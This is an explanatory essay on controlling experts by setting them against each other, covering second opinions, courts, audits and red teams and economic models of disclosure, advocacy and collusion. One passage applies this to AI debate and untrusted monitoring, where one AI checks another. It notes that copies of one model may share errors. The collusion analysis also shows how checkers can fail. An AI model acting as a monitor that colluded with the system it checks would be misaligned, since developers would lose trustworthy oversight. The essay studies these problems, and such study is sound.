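# Setting experts against each other as a way to control humans and AI systems

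## How someone who knows less can check someone who knows more

When people cannot judge the work of an expert or an AI system themselves, one way to control it is to have another expert look for faults in the work. Patients do this when they ask for a second opinion, courts when they hear expert witnesses from both sides, and investors when they rely on auditors. Armies and software companies do it when they order some of their own people to attack a plan or a computer system. Some AI researchers now propose the same method for systems that may come to know more than their developers do.

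Between May 2011 and May 2012, health insurers sent 544 people whose own surgeons had recommended spinal surgery to a hospital in São Paulo for a second opinion. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues, 2017) followed the 485 who joined the study. Each patient saw a physiatrist (a doctor of physical medicine and rehabilitation) and then a general orthopaedic surgeon who did not operate on spines. Neither doctor knew what the first surgeon had diagnosed or proposed. Unless both thought surgery unnecessary, the case went to a board of nine senior spine surgeons.

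The board still advised surgery for 143 of the 425 patients who completed the procedure, about a third, and the same operation for only 66. It recommended physiotherapy and other conservative care to 235 and concluded that the remaining 47 had no spinal condition. Another 60 patients never attended the board. If it had recommended surgery to all of them, the share advised to have surgery would still have been only 42 per cent.

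Lenza and colleagues admit that they cannot know which opinion was more correct. Their procedure could also catch a needless operation but not a missed one, because the board never saw the patients whom the first two doctors had steered away from surgery. Those two doctors drew hospital salaries and may have wanted to justify their role by disagreeing. The board's members, by contrast, had a reason to favour surgery, since one of them, drawn at random, performed any operation at the hospital. A year later, average pain and disability scores did not differ significantly between the patients the hospital had operated on and those it had treated conservatively, although a larger share of the surgical group reported a worthwhile drop in pain (81 against 65 per cent). More than half of all the patients had gone elsewhere for treatment, and their outcomes are unknown.

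### Why ordinary supervision fails

The principal is the person or body that relies on an expert and bears the result, such as a patient, a court, a regulator or an AI developer. An expert is a person or AI system that knows more about the matter than the principal does. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) uses a stricter definition, which requires a large stock of true beliefs in the field and the skill to apply them to new questions. The looser definition is more useful for thinking about control, because a patient has much the same trouble supervising a mediocre surgeon as a brilliant one.

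A supervisor can normally check work by examining it or by waiting for the result. Examining it fails when the supervisor cannot understand the work. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and he supposes that such statements make up a good part of any expert's argument. The layperson also cannot tell whether these statements support the conclusion.

Waiting for the result can fail too. Economists use the term credence goods for purchases such as medical treatment and car repairs, where the buyer is worse placed than an expert to judge what he needs (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). If a mechanic replaces a part that was working, the customer still gets back a car that runs. A patient whose back stops hurting after a needless operation can reasonably believe that the surgery helped. In São Paulo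 both groups of patients improved over the year, so a patient could not have known from her own recovery whether she had needed her treatment.

Ordinary people can eventually see for themselves whether some expert predictions were right. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not check the prediction, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right earns trust without anyone being appointed to check them.

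Even when the truth eventually comes out, checking advice against it is a poor guard against an expert who bluffs. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models an adviser who wants to look competent and may be asked a question that nobody could answer. A competent adviser learns the answer to every other question, while an incompetent one never learns any. When the question is unanswerable, both do better by guessing than by admitting they don't know, and later comparison of the advice with the truth never removes this incentive. The client can remove it by finding out whether the question was answerable, because a competent adviser would have known that it wasn't and an incompetent one could not have told. Other experts are well placed to supply that information, for instance through peer review. The model is simple, with every adviser either good or useless, but it gives a reason to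 hire a second expert even when the facts eventually come out.

### Four arrangements

A checker is an expert asked to find faults in another expert's work. An advocate is an expert who gains when one particular side wins. A judge decides between opposed experts, and can be a juror, an official, or a human or AI model ruling on a debate. The table shows how each of the four common arrangements usually combines these roles.

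| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker gains by finding a fault | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The patient, a doctor or the insurer | The patient or the insurer | Often nothing; sometimes a new patient | The patient, within what the insurer will fund |
| Adversarial proceeding | Each side picks its own | Each side | A win for the paying side, and more such work | A jury or a trial judge |
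| Audit | The audited organisation or its owners | The audited organisation | No thanks from the client; safety from later blame | Investors, lenders, regulators |
| Red team | The organisation's leaders | The organisation | Credit for doing the job | The same leaders |

*Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed twelve studies and found that first and second opinions agreed on the need for surgery in anywhere from 0 to 83 per cent of cases. The range probably reflects who sends the patients and who examines them, as well as how often the first surgeon is wrong. The review classed six of the services as started by patients, four by doctors and two by insurers, though it counted the São Paulo service under doctors even though insurers sent the patients. None of the twelve studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated the methods of eleven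 as poor. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* reports that independent specialists confirmed only a third of first recommendations and that most patients then followed the second doctor, which is not evidence that the second doctor was right.

The possibility of a second opinion may make experts more honest even if nobody seeks one. In a field study of German car repair, Rasch and Waibel found that garages with more competitors nearby were less inclined to charge for work they had not done, which they attribute to the lower cost of getting a second opinion. Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint the court's own expert, and its drafters expected the mere possibility to have "a sobering effect" on the parties' experts (Saks 2023, *Expert Evidence*). But judges seldom use the power, so it may influence very few of those experts. The Federal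 Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts, began a study of the rule because a member of its board wanted to know why judges seldom used it.

Courts usually rely on the parties to choose, brief, prepare and pay their own experts. If one expert's opinion doesn't help the client, counsel can look for another. Saks cites an experiment in which Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files and assigned them at random to one side or the other. Without any prompting, the experts tended to favour the side that had hired them. Paying experts ensures that someone looks for flaws in each expert's testimony, but it also makes each expert's sincere belief weaker evidence.

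English civil procedure limits the rivalry between experts. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, a party in England and Wales needs the court's permission to call an expert, and the expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. The rules also provide for a single joint expert, who reports on behalf of two or more parties. A court that relies on a joint expert gains neutrality but has nobody whose job is to contradict the expert.

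An auditor is paid by the client, who would generally prefer a clean report, so the auditor's motive to report problems has to come from fear of lawsuits, of losing a licence or of a ruined reputation. A red team, the group that an organisation assigns to attack its own plan, system or judgement, does not have this conflict, at least on paper. It can also often demonstrate the flaws it finds. A director who knows nothing about computers can understand that the team has just read her private email. But a red team cannot demonstrate in the same way that a system is sound, so when it finds nothing, its employers cannot easily tell whether the system is strong or the team is weak.

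Adding a checker is only one way to restrain an expert. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review remedies that change the first expert's own incentives, including legal liability, reputation and the separation of diagnosis from treatment. Real arrangements combine checking with these remedies. For example, the two doctors who opened each São Paulo review could not sell the operation they were assessing.

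### What a check needs

A check gives the principal control only if four conditions hold. The judge must be able to tell which expert is right. The checkers must not collude with each other or with the expert they check, and they must not share the expert's mistake. Someone must be able to act on what the checkers find.

In 1901 Learned Hand, later a celebrated American judge, asked how jurors could choose between two experts' statements when both rest on experience the jurors lack. Experts are needed, he wrote, because jurors are "incompetent for such a task." Goldman answers that a layperson can assess the experts without settling the question. He lists five kinds of evidence: how each expert argues and responds to the other's objections, how many other experts agree, how third parties rate the two (including their credentials), what interests they have, and how often they have been right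 before. Any of these signs can mislead. Goldman notes, for example, that a well-coached witness may look better informed than she is.

Experts collude when they cooperate against the interest of a principal who relies on them to be opposed or independent. They can do this without discussing it. For example, two surgeons in a small town who review each other's patients may each learn over the years that a lenient review brings a lenient review in return, while the patient sees only that the two doctors agree. Economists call this tacit collusion, an understanding that arises from repeated dealings or shared expectations without any explicit agreement.

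She would see the same thing if both had honestly made the same mistake. Correlated error is the tendency of checkers to make the same mistakes without cooperating. Saks gives the example of American arson investigators, who for decades relied on nearly two dozen supposed signs of a deliberate fire. When researchers tested the signs, they found that the signs did not distinguish deliberate fires from accidents. If a defendant had hired a second investigator who relied on the same signs, that investigator's confirmation would have been sincere but worthless as evidence.

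Goldman shows with elementary probability what a second expert adds. Let H be the claim that the patient needs surgery, and let X and Y be two surgeons who both endorse it. On learning this, the patient should multiply her odds on H by

When two experts, X and Y, both endorse a hypothesis H, the strength of the evidence their agreement gives for H is the product of two ratios: [P(X endorses H | H true) / P(X endorses H | H false)] × [P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H false)]. The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to endorse H if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same comparison for Y, given that X endorses H. If Y would endorse H whenever X does, whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

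Y affects the result only through the second fraction. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, that fraction equals one and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose each surgeon recommends surgery to 90 per cent of the patients who need it and 30 per cent of those who do not, and that the patient starts with even odds of needing it. One recommendation raises the odds to three to one, or 75 per cent. Recommendations from two surgeons whose errors are independent raise them to nine to one, or 90 per cent. If the surgeons all misjudge exactly the same patients, the probability stays at 75 per cent whether two or ten of them recommend surgery.

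In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds for surgeons who all make exactly the same mistakes, but a patient is badly placed to judge how closely real experts resemble that case.

One obvious response is to pick checkers from outside the field. Many American courts used to admit a new scientific technique only if it had won general acceptance in its field, which left open whom to ask. Saks reports that with voiceprints, a method of identifying a speaker from a recording, every court that consulted only voiceprint examiners admitted the evidence, and every court that also consulted acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians excluded it. The examiners may have shared a mistake, or they may have been protecting their livelihoods.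 An outsider would find it hard to tell which, and so hard to choose a remedy, because new incentives do nothing to correct an honest mistake and new training does little about self-interest.

The last condition is easy to overlook. The São Paulo patients could ignore the second opinion, have the operation anyway and still get their money back from the insurer. By contrast, one American insurer in Ferreira and colleagues' review required most patients to see a physiatrist before any surgeon, and paid surgeons only for services it had approved. A red team's report goes to leaders who can ignore it, and who may have staked their careers on the plan it criticises.

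Like patients with their doctors, AI developers increasingly rely on work they cannot fully check, such as code or proofs written by their models. This has led to interest in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, and in untrusted monitoring, in which an AI system that may itself be untrustworthy checks another. Some supporters argue that because courts, ministries and company boards already govern people far more expert than themselves, humans could govern AI systems more capable than they are. This precedent applies to AI only to the extent that the four conditions hold. Human experts usually differ in their teachers, employers and ambitions, whereas two copies of one model share all their training and may well make the same errors. On the other hand, a developer, unlike a court questioning a witness, can ask a model the same question a thousand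 times without the model remembering its earlier answers.

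## The case that rival experts reveal the truth

Lawyers have long argued that hearing opposing witnesses helps a court find the truth. Economists have tried to work out when they are right, using models in which every expert pursues her own interest. The models simplify a great deal, but they show which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

Many of these results concern verifiable evidence, which an expert can withhold but cannot fake. A blood test or a signed contract can be such evidence, if the principal can tell what it is. The results therefore apply best where an expert can show a layperson something, and less well to the statements that Goldman calls esoteric.

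### Evidence that experts can hide but not fake

Suppose a surveyor has scored a house between 0 and 100, and only the seller has the survey. She can show it to a buyer or withhold it. If the score is 100, she will show it. The buyer can work out that a seller who withholds her survey must have a lower score, so he offers her the average price for houses scoring below 100. A seller with a score of 99 would get more by showing her survey, so she shows it too. That leaves 98 as the highest score a seller might withhold, and the same reasoning applies all the way down the scale. The buyer therefore learns the score by assuming the worst about anything the seller leaves out, even though his only adviser wants him to overpay.

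Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, questioned the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and about what the parties want. These conditions are demanding. A house buyer, for example, must know that a survey exists, what it covers and that the seller wants a high price. If he has never heard of subsidence, he will not notice that the page on it is missing.

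Opposed experts can make up for this sort of ignorance. Suppose a judge must set the damages a factory owes a neighbour for polluting her well, and both sides hold the same hundred water tests. The factory's lawyers present every clean test and the neighbour's lawyers present every dirty one, so the judge sees all hundred, even without realising that each side shows only the tests that help it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for scepticism and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

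The naive judge is safe because, whenever he is about to get the damages wrong, one of the parties would prefer the right figure and can prove it. Extra witnesses protect him only if they have this motive. If he heard from two factories on the same river, both would withhold the tests that showed pollution. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, and that in some settings he needs both rival informants and scepticism.

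The house buyer's reasoning also weakens once silence has an innocent explanation. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study experts who sometimes have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Say an expert wants the principal to believe that a drug works. With probability p she has evidence, which would put the chance that the drug works at some figure s. She discloses the evidence if s is above a cut-off t, and otherwise pretends to know nothing. On hearing nothing, the principal puts the chance that the drug works at

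[(1 − p) × π + p × F(t) × m(t)] / [(1 − p) + p × F(t)]

Here π is his estimate beforehand, F(t) is the probability that her evidence falls below the cut-off t, and m(t) is the average value of evidence below the cut-off. If disclosing and concealing are both free, the cut-off is the value at which an expert does equally well by disclosing her evidence or concealing it.

For example, suppose the principal initially thinks the drug has a one in two chance of working. The expert has evidence 75 per cent of the time, and that evidence is equally likely to put the chance anywhere between 0 and 1. She then hides the worst third of it, and a principal who hears nothing puts the chance that the drug works at one in three. If she has evidence 96 per cent of the time, she can hide only the worst sixth. Confirming that the tests took place therefore helps the principal learn the results, even without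 seeing them, because the expert can hide less.

Adding a rival does not change her cut-off. Kartik and colleagues show that when messages cost nothing and each expert has separate evidence, every expert discloses exactly what she would have disclosed alone, whether the others share her bias or oppose it. This is because she wants the principal's estimate to be as favourable as possible before he considers the other experts' evidence. He still learns whatever the rival reveals, but the rival cannot produce the evidence that the first expert hides, unlike the neighbour's lawyers, who held the same water tests as the other side.

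### Paying experts to search

The experts discussed so far already had their evidence. In practice, someone has to search for it, and the principal usually cannot observe that work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers a reason to divide the work between people who each defend one side. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model in *Advocates*.

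A hypothetical regulator can tighten the legal limit on a pesticide, relax it or leave it alone. Evidence of harm alone justifies tightening it, evidence of benefit alone justifies relaxing it, and having both or neither justifies leaving it alone. The regulator can see the evidence an investigator brings him, but a court can't verify it, so he can't write an enforceable contract that pays her for it. A court can verify his decision, so he has to base her pay on that.

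This makes it expensive to motivate one person to investigate both sides. If she finds evidence of both harm and benefit, the two cancel out. The regulator then does what he would have done without her work, and she earns the same as if she had done none.

Suppose that each search costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. The regulator pays her a reward, w, whenever he moves the limit in either direction. Also paying her when he leaves the limit unchanged would weaken her incentive to search, since he is certain to leave it unchanged if she does nothing.

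| What the investigator does | Chance that the limit moves | Expected pay | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches one side | 0.30 | 0.30w | 1 |
| Searches both sides | 0.42 | 0.42w | 2 |

The second search gains her the reward in 21 per cent of cases, when only the second succeeds, and loses it for her in 9 per cent, when both succeed. It therefore raises her chance of payment by only 0.12. Since the search costs her 1, the reward must be at least 1/0.12, or 8.33, for her to do it. At that reward, her expected pay is 3.5, and the two searches cost her 2.

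The regulator could instead hire two advocates, one to look for harm and one to look for benefit, and pay each only when her side wins. An advocate who searches wins if she finds something and her opponent does not, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A reward of 4.76 is enough to make her search. Each advocate earns 1 on average, so the regulator pays 2 in total, which equals the cost of the searching.

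If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, each advocate needs a reward of K/[x(1 − x)]. Beniers and colleagues derive the same figure when each side has one period to search. By the same reasoning, a single investigator needs K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The difference is small when evidence is scarce. At a success rate of 0.1, the single investigator's expected pay is 2.25K, against 2K for the pair. The gap widens as evidence becomes easier to find. Once the success rate reaches one half, no reward of this kind will make one person search both sides, because a second search is at least as likely to lose her the reward as to win it.

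Even these figures are too favorable to the single investigator, because they assume she commits to both searches before she sees any result. If she can look at one side first and finds something there, she will stop, because finding something on the other side too could only lose her the reward.

The argument relies heavily on the rule that pay depends on the decision. If the regulator could pay for each finding instead, a fee of 3.33 per finding would motivate either one investigator or two, and the regulator would expect to pay 2 in both cases. Advocates might still have an advantage. *Advocates* prompted later work on this point, including *Partisan Advocates*, published in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, which studies contracts that depend on the information as well as the decision. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially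 when each argues one side.

The timing of evidence causes more trouble. Beniers and colleagues allow two rounds of searching, and evidence can emerge after either one. Once the advocate for harm has found something in the first round, the advocate for benefit can no longer win outright. At best she can restore the existing limit, so she will keep searching only if the regulator also pays her for that result. But then both advocates have some chance of being paid for doing nothing, so the regulator has to raise the reward for an outright win to keep them searching.

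Their formulas show how costly this can be. If evidence exists on each side half the time, and a round of searching finds existing evidence six times in ten, the first round succeeds with probability 0.3, as before. The second succeeds with probability only 0.17, because an empty first round suggests there is nothing to find. The regulator must pay each advocate 5.83 when the limit does not change and 11.67 when her side wins. Each advocate expects to earn 5.83 for searches that cost her 1.7 on average.

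Having the advocates take turns removes the excess, so each again expects to earn no more than her costs. One advocate searches in the first round, and the regulator bases the second advocate's contract on the result. He pays the second advocate for restoring the existing limit if the first found evidence, and for winning if the first found nothing. Each side now gets one round of searching instead of two, unless the regulator waits longer. Beniers and colleagues see this pattern in European budgets, where spending ministries first make the case for more money and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut.

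They assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, so an advocate in their model affects the regulator's decision only by finding evidence or failing to find it. The model therefore leaves out the bias towards the hiring side that Saks reports among forensic experts.

### When experts can only give their opinion

A surgeon may recommend an operation based on experience that she cannot show to anyone. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by offering it and the listener cannot check it. They usually analyse it by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of speaking and listening that neither party would gain by changing alone.

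Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed how much a single biased expert can convey in this way. Suppose the right budget for a bridge is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 million dollars. The engineer knows the right figure but always wants the minister to spend 10 million more. If he took her number at face value, she would add 10 million to it. If he learned to subtract 10 million, she would add 20 million.

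In their model, where losses grow with the square of the error, the most she can credibly tell him is whether the right figure is below or above 30 million. He then spends 15 million if it is below and 65 million if it is above. An engineer who knows that the right figure is exactly 30 million would like to spend 40 million, which is equally far from both budgets. She prefers the smaller budget if the right figure is lower than 30 million and the larger one if it is higher, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted 25 million more than the right figure, instead of 10 million more, she couldn't credibly tell him anything.

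Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, asked what the minister gains by consulting a second engineer who also knows the right figure and has heard the first one's advice. If both engineers want to overspend, he gains nothing, because neither has a reason to correct an exaggeration that suits them both. A patient should be wary for the same reason when two surgeons who both earn money by operating agree that surgery is needed.

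Krishna and Morgan find that if one engineer wants to spend too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps, because the second has a motive to object when the first exaggerates. The minister still cannot learn everything from a single round of advice, since the second engineer's objection may be as self-serving as the claim she objects to. But if the first engineer can answer the objection, the minister can learn the exact figure. This is the best theoretical support for rebuttal in a debate, although it shows only that a fully honest equilibrium can exist. Cheap talk always has another equilibrium, in which the minister ignores the experts.

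When a decision has several parts, experts who are biased about different parts may be more useful than experts who directly oppose each other. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considers such decisions when each expert knows everything relevant. Suppose a minister must set spending on roads and schools. One adviser wants to spend too much on roads but agrees with the minister about schools, and the other wants to spend too much on schools but agrees with him about roads. He can ask the first only about schools and the second only about roads. Each then has an incentive to tell the truth, however strongly she favors spending on the other item.

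When an expert's bias affects both items, the minister can still ask about a combination of the two that the expert has no wish to distort. The method fails only if the two experts' biases lie along the same line. For example, an adviser who wants to move money from schools to roads and one who wants the reverse would both be honest about the total but dishonest about the split, so the minister would never learn the split. Experts who want unrelated things are therefore a better choice here than direct opponents.

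The minister needs to know exactly what each adviser wants, which is often disputed in real politics. Battaglini also assumes that the right answer could lie anywhere. If total spending on the two items is capped, the advisers' reports may together imply a sum above the cap, and the minister will know that someone lied but not who.

Experts can often distort the facts, but doing so takes effort, carries legal risk or damages their reputation. This case falls between hard proof and cheap talk. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two experts with the same information and conflicting interests, where misreporting hurts them more the further they stray from the truth. The decision-maker learns everything in some equilibria, but Vaccari judges these "not plausible". The neighbour and the factory would therefore give the judge a less reliable picture if each could slightly distort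 the water test results, even if their interests were just as opposed.

### When another expert makes things worse

Consulting an extra expert may harm the principal, even though he can always ignore her. The other experts know that he is consulting her, and they may disclose less as a result.

Kartik and colleagues trace this to the fact that when two people disagree, each expects better information to move the other towards their own view, on average. Suppose Anne puts the probability of some claim at 80 per cent and Bob puts it at 40, and both are about to see the result of a test that is right three times in four. Anne expects the result to move Bob to about 50 per cent on average, because she thinks it will probably support her. If the test were infallible, she would expect him to reach 80 per cent on average. Bob likewise expects the result to bring Anne closer to his view, on average.

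An expert with undisclosed good news is in Anne's position. She is more confident than the principal, so she expects other people's evidence to raise his estimate even if she stays silent. If disclosure costs her something, such as a fee to certify a result, she may withhold the news to save the money.

A simplified case shows how badly this can turn out. A firm knows whether its pesticide is safe, and the regulator initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. The firm gains 1 for every percentage point of the regulator's confidence, and proving that the pesticide is safe would cost it 50. If the pesticide is safe, proving it leaves the firm with 50, while staying silent would leave it with at most 30. The firm therefore proves it, so the regulator can infer from silence that a pesticide is unsafe and always learns the truth.

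If a university laboratory that also favours the pesticide joins the firm in advising the regulator, he can no longer always be certain whether the pesticide is safe. If it is safe, the laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of holding its own proof, which it will publish at no cost to itself. The firm can now expect at least 60 from keeping quiet, so it stops paying for proof. A safe pesticide therefore reaches the regulator without evidence four times in ten, and his estimate of the chance that it is safe then falls to 15 per cent.

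The laboratory in this example shares the firm's bias, but Kartik and colleagues report that an extra expert can leave the principal worse off even when she is biased in the opposite direction. They also show that with several experts, the principal can be worse off when disclosure becomes easier or when one expert becomes more likely to have evidence, although either change would help him if he had only one expert. The principal gains the new expert's evidence but loses some of what the others would have told him. Either effect can be larger, so these results don't mean that adding an expert normally does harm.

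The incentive reverses if experts must pay to hide evidence rather than to disclose it. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined 70 million dollars in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. An expert who is only just willing to pay for concealment has worse news than the principal suspects. She expects other experts' evidence to lower his estimate anyway, so she gains less by hiding hers. Each new expert therefore makes the others more candid, and the principal always gains. A principal who plans to add experts would do well to penalise concealment or pay the cost of disclosure himself.

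Adding experts can also weaken each one's motive to search for evidence. In *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts* (2017), the same three economists model experts who decide whether to acquire costly evidence and then whether to reveal it. The more one expert investigates, the less the others gain by investigating, so the principal may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if some of them have opposite biases. The pesticide example with two advocates avoids this problem because the regulator sets each advocate's reward high enough to keep her searching. The principal in the 2017 paper has no such reward to adjust, since the experts care only about what he ends up believing.

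### Which results assume that experts make no side deals

The house buyer example needs no assumption about side deals, because the seller has nobody to make one with. Every result above that relies on rivals assumes that each expert acts for herself. Aköz and Samsonov point out in *Information agreements* that Gentzkow and Kamenica's standard models of competing persuaders also exclude binding agreements between the persuaders.

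Aköz and Samsonov show that rivals cannot all gain by agreeing to withhold information if some weighted sum of their payoffs is the same whatever the principal decides. The result applies to parties who care only about what the principal does and who would otherwise face full disclosure. Two litigants fighting over a fixed sum meet the payoff condition, because whatever one gains the other loses.

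The regulator's two advocates do not satisfy it, since neither earns anything when the limit stays where it is. When both search, their expected pay only covers their costs. If one sits idle, the other wins 30 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 0.43, which they can share by taking turns. The minister's two advisers could also do better by cooperating. If each wants 10 million too much for her favourite item, they can agree to each add 5 million to the figure she gives for the other's item. Each adviser is then about 7 million away from the spending she wants instead of 10 million, and the minister spends 10 million more than he should.

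## The case that experts meant to check each other will collude

The minister's two advisers could both gain by trading favours. The temptation is often greater when one person inspects another's work, because the person being inspected may have money at stake and can offer the inspector a share.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit the economist Jean Tirole with the first study of bribes paid by agents to their supervisors, in 1986. His model has three parties: a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who checks the agent for the principal. Contract theory had generally assumed that supervisors act in the principal's interest, but Tirole's supervisor acts in her own, and the agent can pay her to keep quiet.

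### What it costs to stop a bribe

Suppose a council hires a contractor to repair a bridge, and only he knows whether the ground beneath it is firm or soft. The council has to offer the price for soft ground to be sure of getting the work done. If the ground is firm, he makes an extra £100,000. The council therefore sends an engineer to test the ground. She can hide proof that it is firm, but she cannot fake it. If she shows the council proof, it pays £100,000 less.

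The contractor will pay up to £100,000 for her silence. A bribe is usually worth less to the person who receives it than to the person who pays it, however. He may have to give her brother a job instead of handing her cash, or she may have to spend money hiding what she receives. Let V be the value of silence to the agent, k the share of any side payment that goes to waste, and R the reward the principal pays for a damaging report. The largest bribe the agent would offer is V, which the supervisor values at (1 − k) × V. The principal can therefore rely on her only if

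R ≥ (1 − k) × V

If 20 per cent of the bribe is wasted, the reward must be at least £80,000. The council then keeps £20,000 of the £100,000 it saves, and must pay the engineer's fee from that. If none of the bribe were wasted, the reward would use up the whole saving. Kofman and Lawarrée call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme, in which the supervisor collects everything the agent would have gained.

The council therefore benefits from anything that makes bribery more wasteful. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), Tirole's 1992 version of the model took the waste as given. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort derive the waste from the supervisor's dislike of risk and find that it also depends on the sum at stake and the accuracy of the inspection.

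*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that punishing the contractor more harshly raises the bribe he is willing to pay, and so the cost of preventing collusion. If exposure would also cost him £50,000 in lost business, silence is worth £150,000 to him and the reward must rise to £120,000, which is more than the council saves by learning the truth.

The council may do better by tolerating some bribery. It cannot tell honest engineers from dishonest ones, so a reward large enough to stop bribes also goes to engineers who would have refused them anyway. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) study this choice in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*. In the bridge example, suppose that half of all engineers are honest. If the council pays no reward, it saves £100,000 half the time, or £50,000 on average, compared with £20,000 if it pays the reward. But this calculation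 leaves out that an agent who has a good chance of bribing his supervisor has less reason to behave well.

The contractor might instead pay the engineer not to test the ground at all, so that she has no results to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when inspections are cheap and likely to produce information, but has to worry about it too when they are expensive and often find nothing.

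All of this assumes that the engineer cannot fake evidence against the contractor. If she could, a large reward for damaging reports would tempt her to frame him, or to demand money for not doing so.

### Comparing two reports

A principal who hires a second expert can also discipline the first by comparing their reports. In *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, Gromb and Martimort (2007) work out how much this saves the principal and how much of that saving remains if the experts collude. The experts in their model are unbiased, but they must put in effort that the principal cannot observe, and they can report whatever they like.

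Say a bank is considering a loan to a firm that is as likely to fail as to succeed. The bank will lend only if two separate assessments are favourable. Each assessment costs an expert 1 unit and is right three times in four. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody learns how the firm would have done. The bank can withhold payment from the experts, but it cannot fine them.

If the bank hires two experts, it can pay each 7.11 when both reports are favourable and the firm succeeds, 5.33 when both are unfavourable, and nothing otherwise. An expert who skips the work and guesses will often contradict her colleague and lose her pay. If both do the work, each expects to earn 2.67 more than the work costs her.

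Hiring one expert to do both assessments would cost much more. Like the regulator's single pesticide investigator, she could lose her reward by looking further. The bank also has to pay her the same for one unfavourable result as for two, because it refuses the loan either way and she would report whichever paid more. The table shows what the experts expect to earn above their costs under the cheapest contract that makes them do the work and report the results truthfully.

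| Arrangement | Experts' total gain above costs |
|---|---|
| Two experts, no collusion | 5.33 |
| One expert makes both assessments | 20 |
| Two experts, who can collude with each other and with the bank | 32 |

Collusion eliminates the saving because the contract rewards agreement. The two experts can skip the work, both report that the firm is a bad risk, and collect 5.33 each, twice what each would expect to gain by being honest.

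The bank can also cheat. When both reports are unfavourable, it owes the experts 10.67 in total. If it secretly pays one of them slightly more than 5.33 to change her report, the reports conflict and it owes the other nothing. It refuses the loan either way, so the false report does not harm it. An expert who foresees this will not accept a contract that makes her pay depend on her colleague's report.

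When both kinds of collusion are possible, the bank can base pay only on whether it lends and whether the firm succeeds. It must then pay each of the two experts a large sum for the same result, so it would do better to hire one. Gromb and Martimort find that two experts remain the better choice if the bank can cheat but the experts cannot collude with each other, or if the experts can collude only over whether to do the work. If they can coordinate their reports after doing it, hiring either one expert or two may be better. A principal who can commit to publishing the reports removes his own opportunity to cheat.

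*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) points out that the standard approach in economics assumes that agreements between agents to collude are unenforceable, or that the principal can prevent such agreements at no cost. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) drops this assumption for agents whose private information is related, as it usually is when two experts study the same question.

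The agents are people who would benefit from a public project and know how much they value it. For example, two neighbouring towns might want the government to build a flood barrier. If one town would benefit greatly, the other probably would too. The government can make each town's tax depend on what the other reports, so that a town that understates its benefit risks a penalty when its neighbour tells the truth. If the towns don't collude, even a slight correlation between their benefits is enough for the government to learn the truth and build a barrier of the right size at no extra cost.

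This generally stops working if the towns can coordinate their reports. The government then has to build barriers of the wrong size in some cases to make collusion less attractive. Laffont and Martimort find that the loss nearly disappears when the towns' benefits are almost perfectly correlated, because the government can refuse to build anything if the reports differ. Honest towns would hardly ever report different benefits, so this threat does society little harm, but it is enough to break up the collusion.

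### Making auditors watch each other

One solution is to bring in someone who will not take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 paper compares an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude, with an external auditor, who is expensive but never does. The best contract may use the external auditor at random. In the bridge example, suppose an incorruptible outside engineer retests the ground one time in five, and the council's own engineer loses £400,000 if he finds that she lied. Her expected loss from lying is then £80,000, which equals the most a bribe could be worth to her. The council can rely on her without paying any reward, and it pays for an outside test only one time in five.

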